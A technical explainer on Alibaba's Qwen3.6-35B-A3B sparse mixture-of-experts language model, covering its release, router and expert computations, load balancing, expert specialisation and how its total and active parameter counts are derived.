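# Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: a sparse mixture-of-experts model with three billion active parameters

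## What Alibaba released and the ideas needed to follow it

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a large language model that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, released on April 16, 2026. It has about 35 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output, but uses only about 3 billion of them for each piece of text. Alibaba's Qwen team promoted it mainly for agentic coding, in which a model edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results over many steps. In its release post, Alibaba Cloud reported scores of 73.4 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing faults in real software projects, and 51.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests completing tasks through a command line. Dense models use all their parameters for each piece of text, and the company claimed more broadly that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rivals dense models with several times its number of active parameters.

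### The release

Anyone can download the model's weights (its parameters) and the configuration files needed to run them from Hugging Face and ModelScope, two websites where Alibaba published them. Qwen's collection on Hugging Face offers the model at its original precision, which stores each number in sixteen bits, and in FP8, which uses eight. The licence is Apache 2.0 (Qwen, 2026). It lets people use, modify and redistribute the weights, including commercially, as long as they pass on the licence and its notices. Firms that repackage the model may add their own terms. For example, NVIDIA's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* (2026), a package for the company's DGX Spark computer, comes under NVIDIA's agreements as well as Apache 2.0.

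Alibaba also hosts the model, under the name Qwen3.6-Flash, for customers who don't want to run it themselves. The release post described the service as "coming soon" in one passage and available in another, but Alibaba Cloud listed it as available in a news item on the release. The hosted Qwen3.6-Plus came out earlier, but the 35B model was the first in the Qwen3.6 series with downloadable weights, as CnTechPost's *Alibaba open-sources Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to rival larger AI models in coding* noted. A dense model in the series, Qwen3.6-27B, followed on April 22.

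The model accepts text, images and video and produces only text. By default it writes out its reasoning before answering (thinking mode), but developers can change a setting in the request to make it answer directly (non-thinking mode). Qwen3.6 does not officially support the typed commands that switched modes in the older Qwen3 models.

In the model's name, "Qwen3.6" is the series, "35B" is the total number of parameters in billions, and "A3B" is the number of active parameters, those used to compute one token. The 3 is easily mistaken for the number of experts, the small networks described below. *Memory Inception* (2026), a paper on steering language models, explained that "A3B" in an older model's name referred to its roughly 3.3 billion activated parameters, not its eight activated experts.

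### Tokens, parameters and layers

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A thousand-token answer takes roughly a thousand such passes, so the amount of computation per token matters a great deal. A separate component called a vision encoder converts images and video into vectors, which go in the same sequence as the text.

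The model represents each token as a vector of 2,048 numbers, which vary with the text. It multiplies these vectors by matrices, whose entries are the model's parameters. Training sets these parameters, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and question.

A layer is one stage of the calculation. It takes the vectors of all the tokens, adds a correction to each, and hands the results to the next layer. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 40 layers. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, each layer works in two steps:

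- Attention moves information between tokens. In "Mara dropped the glass because it was wet", the vector for "it" at first carries nothing about glasses. Attention compares it with the vectors of the earlier words and mixes in information from those that match best.
- A feed-forward network then processes each token separately, without access to the others. In outline, it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to 2,048 numbers.

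The two steps alternate throughout the model. By the last layers, a token's vector reflects much of the text before it, and the model uses that vector to predict the next token.

### Many experts in place of one network

In a dense model, every token passes through the entire feed-forward network, so doubling the network's parameters also doubles its arithmetic per token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces that network with N smaller ones, called experts, and a small learned router sends each token to only k of them. If each expert has p parameters, the layer stores N × p parameters but uses only k × p per token, and a designer can raise N without changing k. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, N is 256 and k is 8, and an additional shared expert processes every token. Each layer therefore stores 257 experts and uses 9 for each token. Under the usual rule of thumb of one multiplication and one addition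 per active parameter, the model needs about 6 billion operations per token, while a dense model with 35 billion parameters would need about 70 billion. Memory requirements don't fall in the same way, because the router may send the next token to any of the experts.

Alibaba's published evidence that storing extra experts improves a model comes from an earlier design, which Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* introduced in September 2025. The Qwen team found that adding expert parameters while keeping the number of active experts fixed steadily lowered the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Its model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, matched or slightly beat the dense Qwen3-32B for less than a tenth of the training cost. Part of that saving came from using less data rather than from sparsity, since the team trained the new model on 15 trillion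 tokens, a subset of the 36 trillion it had assembled for Qwen3.

### The layout of the 40 layers

The model's 40 layers form 10 identical groups of four. The first three layers of each group use Gated DeltaNet for attention, a form of linear attention that keeps a fixed-size memory of the text and corrects it with each new token. The fourth uses full attention, in which each token can draw on every earlier one. Qwen calls its version gated attention because it adds a gate that scales the output. In total, the model has 30 Gated DeltaNet layers and 10 full-attention layers. Every layer has an expert block in place of the feed-forward network. Qwen's model card gives this layout, and Unsloth reproduces the card in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-NVFP4*, its compressed version of the model.

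The model combines two kinds of attention because each makes up for the other's weakness. Linear attention needs little compute on long texts but is weak at recalling particular details from them, while full attention recalls details well but needs much more compute. In the Qwen team's experiments for Qwen3-Next, using three linear attention layers for every full attention layer worked better than using either kind alone.

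Each of the model's 40 layers has its own router, 256 routed experts and one shared expert, which makes 40 × 256 = 10,240 routed experts and 40 shared ones in all. Expert 17 in one layer is unrelated to expert 17 in the next. A token passes through eight routed experts and the shared expert in each layer, for a total of 320 routed and 40 shared. Short descriptions of the model, such as NVIDIA's "256 experts (8 routed + 1 shared per token)", often give the impression that it has only 256 experts in all.

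The file sizes support this. *Prefetch-Steered Routing* (2026), a study of running such models with the experts kept outside the graphics processor's memory, measured the FP8 version at 3.2 megabytes per routed expert and 33 gigabytes for all of them together. Dividing 33 gigabytes by 3.2 megabytes gives about 10,300, which agrees with 10,240 after allowing for rounding. A single set of 256 would take up about 0.8 gigabytes.

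### The line of A3B models

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B belongs to a series of models in which Alibaba has kept the active parameters near 3 billion and changed almost everything else.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Experts in each layer | Experts used per token in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2025 | 30.5 billion | 128 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | September 11, 2025 | 80 billion | 512 | 10 + 1 shared |
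| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | February 24, 2026 | 35 billion | 256 | 8 + 1 shared |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | April 16, 2026 | 35 billion | 256 | 8 + 1 shared |

The first of these had a more conventional design. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes it as having 48 layers, all with the same kind of attention, and a maximum text length of 32,768 tokens. Qwen3-Next introduced the shared expert, a much larger pool of experts, and the combination of Gated DeltaNet and full attention. Alibaba said at the time that it would refine this architecture into Qwen3.5. The resulting 35B model has half as many experts per layer as Qwen3-Next and less than half the total parameters.

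Qwen3.6-35B-A3B seems to have the same architecture as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), an attempt to control the older model's behaviour by altering its internal vectors, lists the same 40 layers in 10 groups, the same 2,048-number vectors and the same experts. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026), which recorded the older model's routing decisions, places the full-attention layers at the same positions. On Hugging Face, Qwen tags the newer model with the older one's software label, "qwen3_5_moe". Any difference in ability therefore very probably comes from how Alibaba trained them.

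The Qwen3.8 models that Alibaba released openly in August 2026 did not include one of this size. Alibaba released the successor, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on December 4, 2026, also under Apache 2.0. According to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), it uses a new architecture and natively handles more than a million tokens. Qwen's page on Hugging Face lists 57 billion parameters for it, presumably because the "35B" in its name leaves out the additional embeddings, or stored vectors, that TechNode mentions. The corresponding figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is 36 billion, close to the 35 billion in its name.

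### What Alibaba has documented

Alibaba describes Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mainly in a release post and a model card. The post, titled "Agentic Coding Power, Now Open to All", contains the benchmark tables, with footnotes on how the team ran the tests. The card repeats those tables and adds the dimensions of the architecture, recommended settings and instructions for running the model. Qwen's code repository for the series from Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 contains release dates and a short summary of each generation.

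Qwen does not seem to have published a technical report for this model, meaning a long paper that describes its design, training data and experiments. It asks users to cite the release post, and its repository lists only blog posts for Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8. *dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper by outside researchers on a different type of language model, also cites the blog post and repository for Qwen3.5. Qwen does write technical reports for some of its work. Its paper *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), on a model that also handles sound, cites reports on the Qwen3.8-Next architecture and Qwen3.5-Omni, but cites a blog post for the flagship Qwen3.8-Max.

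The gap matters most for training. NVIDIA's page lists the size of the text, image and video data, and the methods of collecting and labelling them, as "Undisclosed". Alibaba calls the model "fully open-source", but it has released the finished weights without the training data. The official collection also lacks a base model, which is the version that exists after pre-training on large amounts of text and before post-training. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools. Alibaba did publish a base model for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Without one for the newer model, outsiders cannot easily tell which of its abilities came from which stage. The architecture is far more open to inspection, since anyone with the weights can count the parameters and record which experts the router picks.

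## How each layer chooses among 256 experts

After attention in each layer, the router scores the 256 experts for each token. The eight highest-scoring experts and the shared expert each compute an output from the token's vector, and the layer adds a weighted combination of these outputs to the vector.

Most of the details are in public code. Qwen's software label for the model, "qwen3_5_moe", selects code in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running language models. A Japanese walkthrough, *Qwen3.5のモデル構造からMoEを理解する* ("Understanding MoE from the model structure of Qwen3.5"), reproduces much of that code and explains it for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has the same dimensions, according to the copy of Qwen's model card in Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF*.

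### From 256 scores to eight weights

The code first rescales the token's vector to a standard size, which gives a vector x of 2,048 numbers. The router is a matrix R with 2,048 columns and 256 rows, one row for each expert. Multiplying the two gives one score per expert:

z = R x

An expert's score is high when x points in a similar direction to that expert's row. The multiplication has no constant term in vLLM's *llmcompressor.modeling.qwen3_5_moe*, code for compressing models of this type, so no expert has a fixed advantage. Because x already contains information from earlier tokens, the same word can go to different experts in different sentences.

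The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₂₅₆))

The router keeps the eight largest of these and divides each by their total:

wᵢ = pᵢ / (sum of the eight largest p)

*Prefetch-Steered Routing*, whose experiments included Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, describes the model's router as "top-8 softmax routing". Qwen3's MoE models use the final division, according to documentation from the cloud company Together AI. An anonymous diagram, *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B Architecture*, also shows it for this model.

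Dividing the eight selected weights by their sum ensures that the routed part of the output is always a weighted average of eight expert outputs. Without the division, if all 256 experts scored about equally, the top eight would share only about 3% of the total weight. The division also cancels the softmax denominator, so once the eight experts are chosen, their weights depend only on their own scores.

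Other things being equal, the average moves the token's vector furthest when the router strongly prefers one expert. Kim, Soro and Hwang (2026) showed in *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that the average's squared length is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared weights, provided that the experts' outputs are similar in length and only weakly correlated. That sum is 0.125 when the eight weights are equal and nearly 1 when one weight dominates.

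### Inside an expert

Each expert is a small feed-forward network with three matrices. Two of them, G and U, each turn the 2,048 numbers of x into 512. The expert applies a function called SiLU to the first set of 512, multiplies the two sets together number by number (⊙), and uses the third matrix, D, to return to 2,048 numbers:

Eᵢ(x) = Dᵢ (SiLU(Gᵢ x) ⊙ Uᵢ x), where SiLU(a) = a / (1 + exp(−a))

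This design is called SwiGLU. Each number from G controls how much of the matching number from U gets through. Suppose U gives 3 at some position. If G gives 2 there, SiLU(2) is about 1.76 and the product is about 5.3. If G gives −4, SiLU(−4) is about −0.07 and the product is about −0.2. Researchers call each of the 512 positions a neuron.

When the model processes many tokens at once, the code works through the experts one at a time, skipping any that received no tokens. For each remaining expert, it gathers the tokens the router sent there, runs them together through the expert's three matrices, multiplies each result by that token's weight, and adds it to that token's total.

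The shared expert, written S below, has the same structure and the same inner width of 512. It processes every token, so the router doesn't score it. It has a gate of its own, a vector v of 2,048 parameters. The code takes the dot product of v and x and applies the sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), to get a number between 0 and 1. The output of the whole block is then

y = (sum of wᵢ Eᵢ(x) over the eight chosen experts) + σ(v·x) S(x)

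MaxText, Google's open-source code for training language models, has the same formula for Qwen3-Next, and its Qwen3.5 module reuses that code. The shared expert's weight is separate from the weights of the eight routed experts, which sum to one regardless of the gate's value. When the gate's value is close to one, the shared expert has nearly as much weight as the eight routed experts together.

### An example with four experts

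The calculation is easier to follow with four experts, two of them active, and vectors of two numbers. This example sets x to (2, 1), omits the initial rescaling, and uses invented values for the router's rows and the experts' outputs.

| Expert | Row of R | Score z | Softmax p | Weight w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 0.644 | 0.731 | (1, −2) |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.237 | 0.269 | (3, 2) |
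| C | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0.087 | none | not computed |
| D | (−0.5, 0) | −1 | 0.032 | none | not computed |

A's score is 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. A and B have the two highest scores, and their softmax values add up to 0.881, so A's weight is 0.644 / 0.881 = 0.731 and B's is 0.269. The weighted average of their outputs is 0.731 × (1, −2) + 0.269 × (3, 2), or about (1.54, −0.92).

Suppose the shared expert's output is (0.5, 1) and the dot product in its gate is 0. The sigmoid of 0 is 0.5, so the shared expert adds (0.25, 0.5). The block's output is then about (1.79, −0.42), and adding it to the original vector gives (3.79, 0.58), which goes to the next layer.

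The cut-off between chosen and rejected experts is abrupt. If B and C had almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference could swap them, and a different network would process the token. Such swaps seem to be common. Transformers can run a text through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B all at once or one token at a time, and both methods should give the same result. In the tests of *Prefetch-Steered Routing*, the two methods selected different sets of experts in 31% of cases, counting each token in each layer as one case.

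These differences probably do little harm. The study's own software also chose some different sets of experts than Transformers did, yet its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, was within 0.12% of Transformers' over 17 passages. A near-tie usually affects only the choice of the eighth expert, which has the smallest weight. Together AI still recommends computing the router's scores in 32-bit precision, partly so that training and inference software agree.

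### Why the experts are many and small

Qwen could have used fewer, larger experts with the same number of stored and active parameters. An expert with an inner width of 2,048 has four times as many parameters as one with a width of 512, so a layer could hold 64 of the larger experts and use two per token. The router would then have only 2,016 possible pairs to choose from. With 128 experts of width 1,024 and four active, it would have about 10.7 million possible sets. Choosing 8 from 256 allows about 4.1 × 10¹⁴ sets. The older Qwen3-30B-A3B, which chooses 8 from 128, has about 1.4 × 10¹².

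Most of these 4.1 × 10¹⁴ sets cannot have occurred in training. Even if a layer had used a new set for every one of the 36 trillion tokens that Qwen assembled for Qwen3, it would have used less than a tenth of the sets. In practice, having many small experts lets the router combine them more finely. A large expert has to handle many unrelated kinds of token, while small experts can each handle fewer kinds and work together as needed.

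This argument comes from *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), by Dai and colleagues at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They split each expert into several smaller ones and activated proportionally more of them, which kept computation the same. They also added shared experts. Their 2-billion-parameter model performed about as well as a conventional MoE model with 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation, although that comparison tested the two ideas together.

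Qwen adopted both ideas early. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 64 routed experts per layer, 8 of them active, and argues that small experts offer "a richer set of expert combinations" for the same number of parameters.

Small experts also have drawbacks. The router's matrix grows with the number of experts, though at 256 × 2,048 it has only about 2% as many parameters as the nine experts that process a token. Graphics processors handle a few large matrix multiplications more efficiently than many small ones.

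### What the shared expert is for

Some processing, such as handling common grammar, is useful for almost any token. If a layer has only routed experts, many of them may have to learn it separately, since any of them might receive a token that needs it. A shared expert can learn it once and leave the routed experts free to differ from one another. Dai and colleagues gave this reasoning in *DeepSeekMoE*, but they credited the basic design to Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft, who in 2022 combined a fixed network with a routed expert for each token. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* cites both papers.

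Dai and colleagues switched off the shared expert in their trained model and activated one more routed expert to keep the computation equal. The loss on a standard collection of text rose sharply, from 1.808 to 2.414, so the trained model relied on its shared expert for something that the routed experts didn't provide. This doesn't prove that shared experts make models better, because a model trained without one could have learned to do the same work elsewhere.

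Qwen2's MoE model had shared experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B had none, and Qwen3-Next brought one back. Alibaba Cloud explained Qwen3-Next's combination of ten routed experts and one shared expert only as "maximizing resource usage without hurting performance", and did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the shared expert.

### How routing can fail in training

Each training step adjusts parameters according to how they affected the model's predictions, so an expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it. An expert that happens to be slightly more useful early in training can therefore receive more tokens, improve faster, and get even higher scores from the router. Eventually a few experts may process most of the text while the rest take up memory and contribute little. Shazeer and colleagues described this collapse in 2017, as *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*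 recounts.

The usual remedy is to add a load-balancing loss to the prediction loss that training minimises:

L = N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens for which expert i was chosen, and Pᵢ is that expert's average softmax value before the selection. If 256 experts share the load evenly, each f is 8/256 and each P is 1/256, so L is 8. If every token goes to the same eight experts and they receive all the probability, L is 256. In the example with four experts, L is 2 for an even load and about 3.5 if every token in the batch has the scores in the table.

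Training reduces the loss by adjusting P, the average softmax values. It can't adjust the fractions f directly because they come from counts, which a small change in the router's parameters usually leaves unchanged. The loss pushes down hardest on the softmax values of experts with a large f, so the scores of overused experts fall until some of their tokens go to other experts.

A coefficient, α, sets the weight of this loss relative to the prediction loss. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a default of 0.001 for this type of model. Alibaba hasn't disclosed the value it used in training.

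*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* compares three values of α for further training of existing models on a mixture of Hebrew and English. With α at 0.02, the loss jumped early and recovered slowly and unevenly. With α at 0, the routing stayed close to its original pattern and adapted poorly to the new text. A value of 0.002 gave a smooth decline to a lower final loss, and the rest of the paper's experiments used it.

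The Transformers version of the load-balancing loss pools the routing data from all layers before computing f and P, as if experts with the same number in different layers were one expert. Heavy use of an expert in one layer can therefore offset light use of the same-numbered expert in another, so during further training the loss can be low even when individual layers are unbalanced.

### Balancing over the global batch

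Large training runs split each batch of text among many processors. The portion a processor handles at one time, called a micro-batch, may contain only a few documents. Software for training MoE models commonly computed the load-balancing loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. Zihan Qiu and colleagues on the Qwen team argued in *Demons in the Detail* (2025) that this hinders specialisation because it pushes the router to spread the tokens of almost every document over all the experts.

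Suppose again that there are four experts, two of them active for each token, and that a batch contains a program and a Chinese news story. The router sends all the program's tokens to A and B and all the story's tokens to C and D, with equal weights in each pair. L is 4 if it is computed for each document separately. This is the worst possible value, so training would break up the division of labour. Over both documents together, each expert handles half the tokens and L is 2, the value for an even load.

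Qiu and colleagues therefore had the processors share their counts, so that each computed the loss with f measured over the global batch. This takes little communication, since the processors share only one number per expert in each layer. The team trained models with up to 42.8 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. Global balancing lowered perplexity and improved benchmark results, and the experts specialised more clearly by subject. However, the load can be uneven within a micro-batch, which may leave some processors idle until others finish.

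The Qwen3-Next experiments in which extra experts lowered the training loss used global balancing, which Alibaba Cloud mentioned as a condition of that result. Extra experts can only help if the router sends them tokens. Alibaba hasn't said whether it also used global balancing to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but the model's design comes directly from Qwen3-Next.

The Qwen team also changed the router's initialisation for Qwen3-Next. Before training, the rows of R are random. An expert's score is proportional to the length of its row, so experts whose rows happen to be longer get more extreme scores and reach the top more often. The team normalised the router's initial parameters to give every expert an equal chance of being chosen early in training. It listed this among several stability measures and didn't report the effect of each one separately.

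### What the experts specialise in

Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, so any specialisation develops during training. Some researchers have found experts that favour particular subjects, while others have found that routing depends mostly on the current token, whatever the text is about.

Evidence on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B itself comes from Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They ran six models on nine groups of text, which covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. Some groups consisted of multiple-choice questions and others of free text. Each group had 128 documents, half for finding patterns and half for checking them. In each layer, the researchers gave every neuron in every routed expert an importance score for each group:

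importance = √(sum over tokens of (w × a)²) × ‖d‖

Here w is the expert's routing weight for the token, a is the neuron's value after the SwiGLU multiplication, and ‖d‖ is the length of the neuron's column in D. The score reflects how much the neuron adds to the block's output over the group of texts. A layer of Qwen3.6 has 256 × 512 = 131,072 neurons, and the main analysis selected the top 6.25%, or 8,192, for each group.

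Two samples from the same group of text shared 58–74% of their top neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different groups shared 15–24%, and random selection would give about 6%. Each model's most active neurons therefore depend on the kind of text.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for experts with a disproportionate number of neurons that were important for only one group. For each group, about 13% of Qwen3.6's experts qualified, or 34 of the 256 in a layer, and they contained 83% of the neurons important only to that group. The table's last column shows how much more of the routing these experts received on the held-out half of their own group than on other text.

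| Model | Experts that favour a given group | Share of the group's exclusive neurons they hold | Extra share of routing on their own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 23.3% | 66.4% | 3.7 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16.2% | 83.1% | 26.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 13.6% | 83.0% | 19.2 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.4% | 83.4% | 20.7 points |

The results for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 are almost the same. Zhou and colleagues also followed three other model families through training and found that post-training hardly changed the ranking of neurons by importance. If the two Qwen models differ mainly in post-training, their similar results would be unsurprising, but Alibaba hasn't said whether they do.

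These figures probably overstate how neatly the experts divide the subjects. The importance score includes the routing weight and rises as an expert receives more tokens, so some agreement between important neurons and routing is built in. In Qwen3.6, the median correlation between the two was 0.57. When the researchers corrected for how often the router used each expert, the association remained in all six models but was much weaker, with medians between 0.16 and 0.38.

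The top neurons depended on the format of the text as well as its subject. For the same kind of content, multiple-choice questions and free text shared only 35% of their top neurons on average across the six models, while two samples in the same format shared more than 60%. Individual experts also contained important neurons for several groups. Calling one of them "the medicine expert" would therefore be misleading, even if the router selects it more often for medical text.

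This helps to explain the earlier disagreement. Words that occur in every kind of text accounted for some of the overlap between groups, as expected if routing depends on the token. But most of the difference between groups remained when Zhou and colleagues compared only those words.

*SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found specialisation on a finer scale in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal vectors into many separate features, many of which people can interpret. They trained one with about a million features for each of three layers, and measured how much each of the eight active experts contributed to a feature. A few of the eight made most of the contribution. The eight experts' routing weights were much more even than their contributions, so the weights alone couldn't explain the concentration. The result may not fully apply to Qwen3.6,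 which has twice as many experts per layer and a shared expert that the older model lacks.

### How evenly the model uses its experts

Even if experts are used evenly across a huge training corpus, a single text can use them very unevenly. *Prefetch-Steered Routing* offers indirect evidence of this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In one test, the software kept a quarter of the routed experts in the graphics processor's memory and copied in others as needed. If every expert were equally likely at each step, about 240 of the 320 routed experts that a token uses would be missing from memory, but the software made only 54 copies per token. The model must have repeatedly used a limited group of experts. The test doesn't show whether the model favours that group on all texts or only on the text it was processing.

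Researchers have measured imbalance between languages in an older relative. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* recorded the routing of Qwen3-30B-A3B's base model on about 1,300 matching passages in Hebrew and English. It measured evenness by entropy:

H = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + … + q_N log₂ q_N)

where qᵢ is expert i's share of all the routing choices in a layer. With 128 experts, H is 7 bits if all have equal shares. It would be 5 bits if the router used only 32 of them equally. For Hebrew, entropy dropped sharply in the last layers, as the router concentrated tokens on a small set of experts. English showed little of this. A separate comparison found a similar pattern for Japanese.

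The likely cause is that the model had seen much less Hebrew than English. When the researchers trained it further on text that was about 60% Hebrew and 40% English, the imbalance shrank and the two languages shared more experts. Hebrew benchmark results also improved, but the extra Hebrew training could have raised them directly rather than through more even routing. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a different architecture and undisclosed training data, so it may not have the same weakness. Anyone could check by repeating the measurement on its open weights.

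## Where the 35 billion parameters sit and which 3 billion are used

Both numbers in the model's name follow from dimensions that Alibaba has published. Nearly all the parameters are in matrices, and a matrix that turns m numbers into n numbers has m × n parameters, so multiplying each matrix's input and output widths and adding up the results reproduces the totals.

### Counting what the model stores

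Each expert's three matrices have 3 × 2,048 × 512 = 3,145,728 parameters. The 10,240 routed experts together have 32.2 billion, and the rest of the language model has about 2.4 billion.

| Component | Calculation | Stored (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 3.15 million × 256 × 40 layers | 32.21 | 1.01 |
| Shared experts | 3.15 million × 40 layers | 0.13 | 0.13 |
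| Routers | 256 × 2,048 × 40 layers | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 33.7 million × 30 layers | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Full attention | 27.3 million × 10 layers | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Input vocabulary table | 248,320 × 2,048 | 0.51 | one row |
| Output vocabulary table | 248,320 × 2,048 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Total | | 34.66 | 2.95 |

The table leaves out small components, such as the shared experts' gates, which have fewer than a million parameters between them.

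The attention rows rely on the configuration file that Unsloth publishes with its copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose dimensions match those on Qwen3.6's model card. A full-attention layer computes queries, keys and values, the vectors it uses to compare tokens and move information between them. It has 16 query heads (parallel attention calculations) of 256 numbers each, or 4,096 in all. The file also enables the output gate, which is computed with the same matrix as the queries and doubles that matrix's output to 8,192 numbers. Keys and values take 512 numbers each, and a last matrix turns 4,096 numbers back into 2,048. The layer therefore has 2,048 × (8,192 + 512 + 512 + 4,096) parameters, or 27.3 million.

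For each token, a Gated DeltaNet layer computes 2,048 numbers each for queries and keys, 4,096 each for values and the gate, and 64 for control signals. The matrices that produce these numbers, the output matrix and a short filter over neighbouring tokens have 33.7 million parameters in total.

The configuration file also confirms that the two vocabulary tables are separate. The input table holds the initial vector for each token, and the output table turns the final vector into a score for each possible next token. Some models use one table for both, which would save 0.51 billion parameters here.

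Measured file sizes agree with these calculations. FriendliAI's *How this was quantized*, a page about a compressed version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, gives the original size of the routed experts as 60.00 gibibytes. At two bytes per parameter, that equals 32.21 billion parameters. The sizes it gives for Gated DeltaNet and full attention equal 1.01 billion and 0.27 billion parameters, respectively.

Hugging Face shows 36 billion parameters for the model because its count includes two more components, the multi-token prediction (MTP) module and the vision encoder. The MTP module predicts several tokens ahead so that the main model can check them together. FriendliAI compressed 31,488 expert matrices, of which 30,720 are in the 40 main layers. The other 768 are three matrices for each of 256 experts, so the MTP module must have its own full set of experts. Those experts have 0.81 billion parameters,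 and the whole module has about 0.84 billion. The vision encoder has about 0.45 billion if it follows the standard design for its listed dimensions. Adding both components to 34.66 billion gives about 35.95 billion.

### Counting what one token uses

The 320 routed experts that process a token together have 1.01 billion parameters. The model also uses every shared expert, router and attention matrix for each token. To predict the next token, it multiplies the final vector by the whole output table. It copies only one row of 2,048 numbers from the input table for each token.

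The total of 2.95 billion in the table above includes the output table but not the input table. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) uses the same convention. Including the whole input table would raise the total to 3.45 billion, and leaving out both tables would lower it to 2.44 billion. Small differences between the advertised active counts of two models may therefore mean little.

The routed experts contain 93% of the stored parameters but only 34% of the active ones, or 38% if the shared experts are included. The attention layers contain less than 4% of the stored parameters but 44% of the active ones. Most of the remaining active parameters are in the output table.

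Because of this imbalance, doubling the number of routed experts would add 32 billion stored parameters but only 0.02 billion active ones, for the extra rows in the routers. Using four routed experts per token instead of eight would reduce the active parameters by only 17%. FriendliAI compressed only the routed experts because the other components take up little space and every token depends on them. It did not test whether leaving those components uncompressed improved the model's answers.

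About 8.5% of the parameters in the table are active for any one token. Sebastian Raschka, who lists this share for many open models, gives 8.6%, calculated from the rounded figures in the model's name. Kimi Linear 48B-A3B also has about 3 billion active parameters but is sparser, at 6.3%.

### What the active count does and doesn't measure

The number of active parameters mainly measures how much arithmetic the model does per token. At two operations per active parameter, the model needs about 5.9 billion operations to process a token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (Ludziejewski, Pióro et al., 2025, *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*), so the small active count reduced the computation needed to train the model as well as to run it.

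Some of attention's arithmetic involves no parameters, so the active parameter count doesn't reflect it. In a full-attention layer, each of the 16 heads compares the current token's query with the keys of all T tokens so far and then averages their values. Each step takes 2 × 256 × T operations per head. Over 16 heads and 10 layers, the two steps together take 163,840 × T operations for each new token.

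| Tokens so far | Operations using parameters | Extra operations in full attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.9 billion | 0.16 billion |
| 36,000 | 5.9 billion | 5.9 billion |
| 262,144 | 5.9 billion | 43 billion |

At the model's native limit of 262,144 tokens, the extra work is seven times the work measured by the active parameter count. The Gated DeltaNet layers also do a small amount of arithmetic that doesn't involve parameters, but it doesn't grow with the length of the text.

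The active count also says little about storage, since all 35 billion parameters have to be kept somewhere. When a server processes several tokens at once, it also needs more than eight experts in each layer. *Inference economics of language models* gives the expected number for b tokens:

experts needed = 256 × (1 − (1 − 8/256)^b)

This gives 8 experts for one token, 57 for eight tokens, 163 for 32 and 252 for 128. The formula assumes that the router picks experts independently for each token and is equally likely to pick any expert. Tokens from the same text tend to share experts, so the real numbers are probably lower.

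For these reasons, a model with 3 billion active parameters usually runs more slowly than a dense model with 3 billion parameters. The research group Epoch AI concluded that mixture-of-experts models are cheaper to run than dense models with the same total parameter count, but more expensive than dense models with the same active count. *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers* (2026), which adapted language models to search for documents, similarly found that its sparse models were slower than dense ones with similar active counts, though they could be much faster than larger dense models that searched about as well.

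### The square-root rule

People often want to know what size of dense model a sparse one is equivalent to. A popular rule of thumb takes the geometric mean of the two parameter counts:

equivalent dense size = √(total × active)

For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this is √(35 × 3), or about 10 billion.

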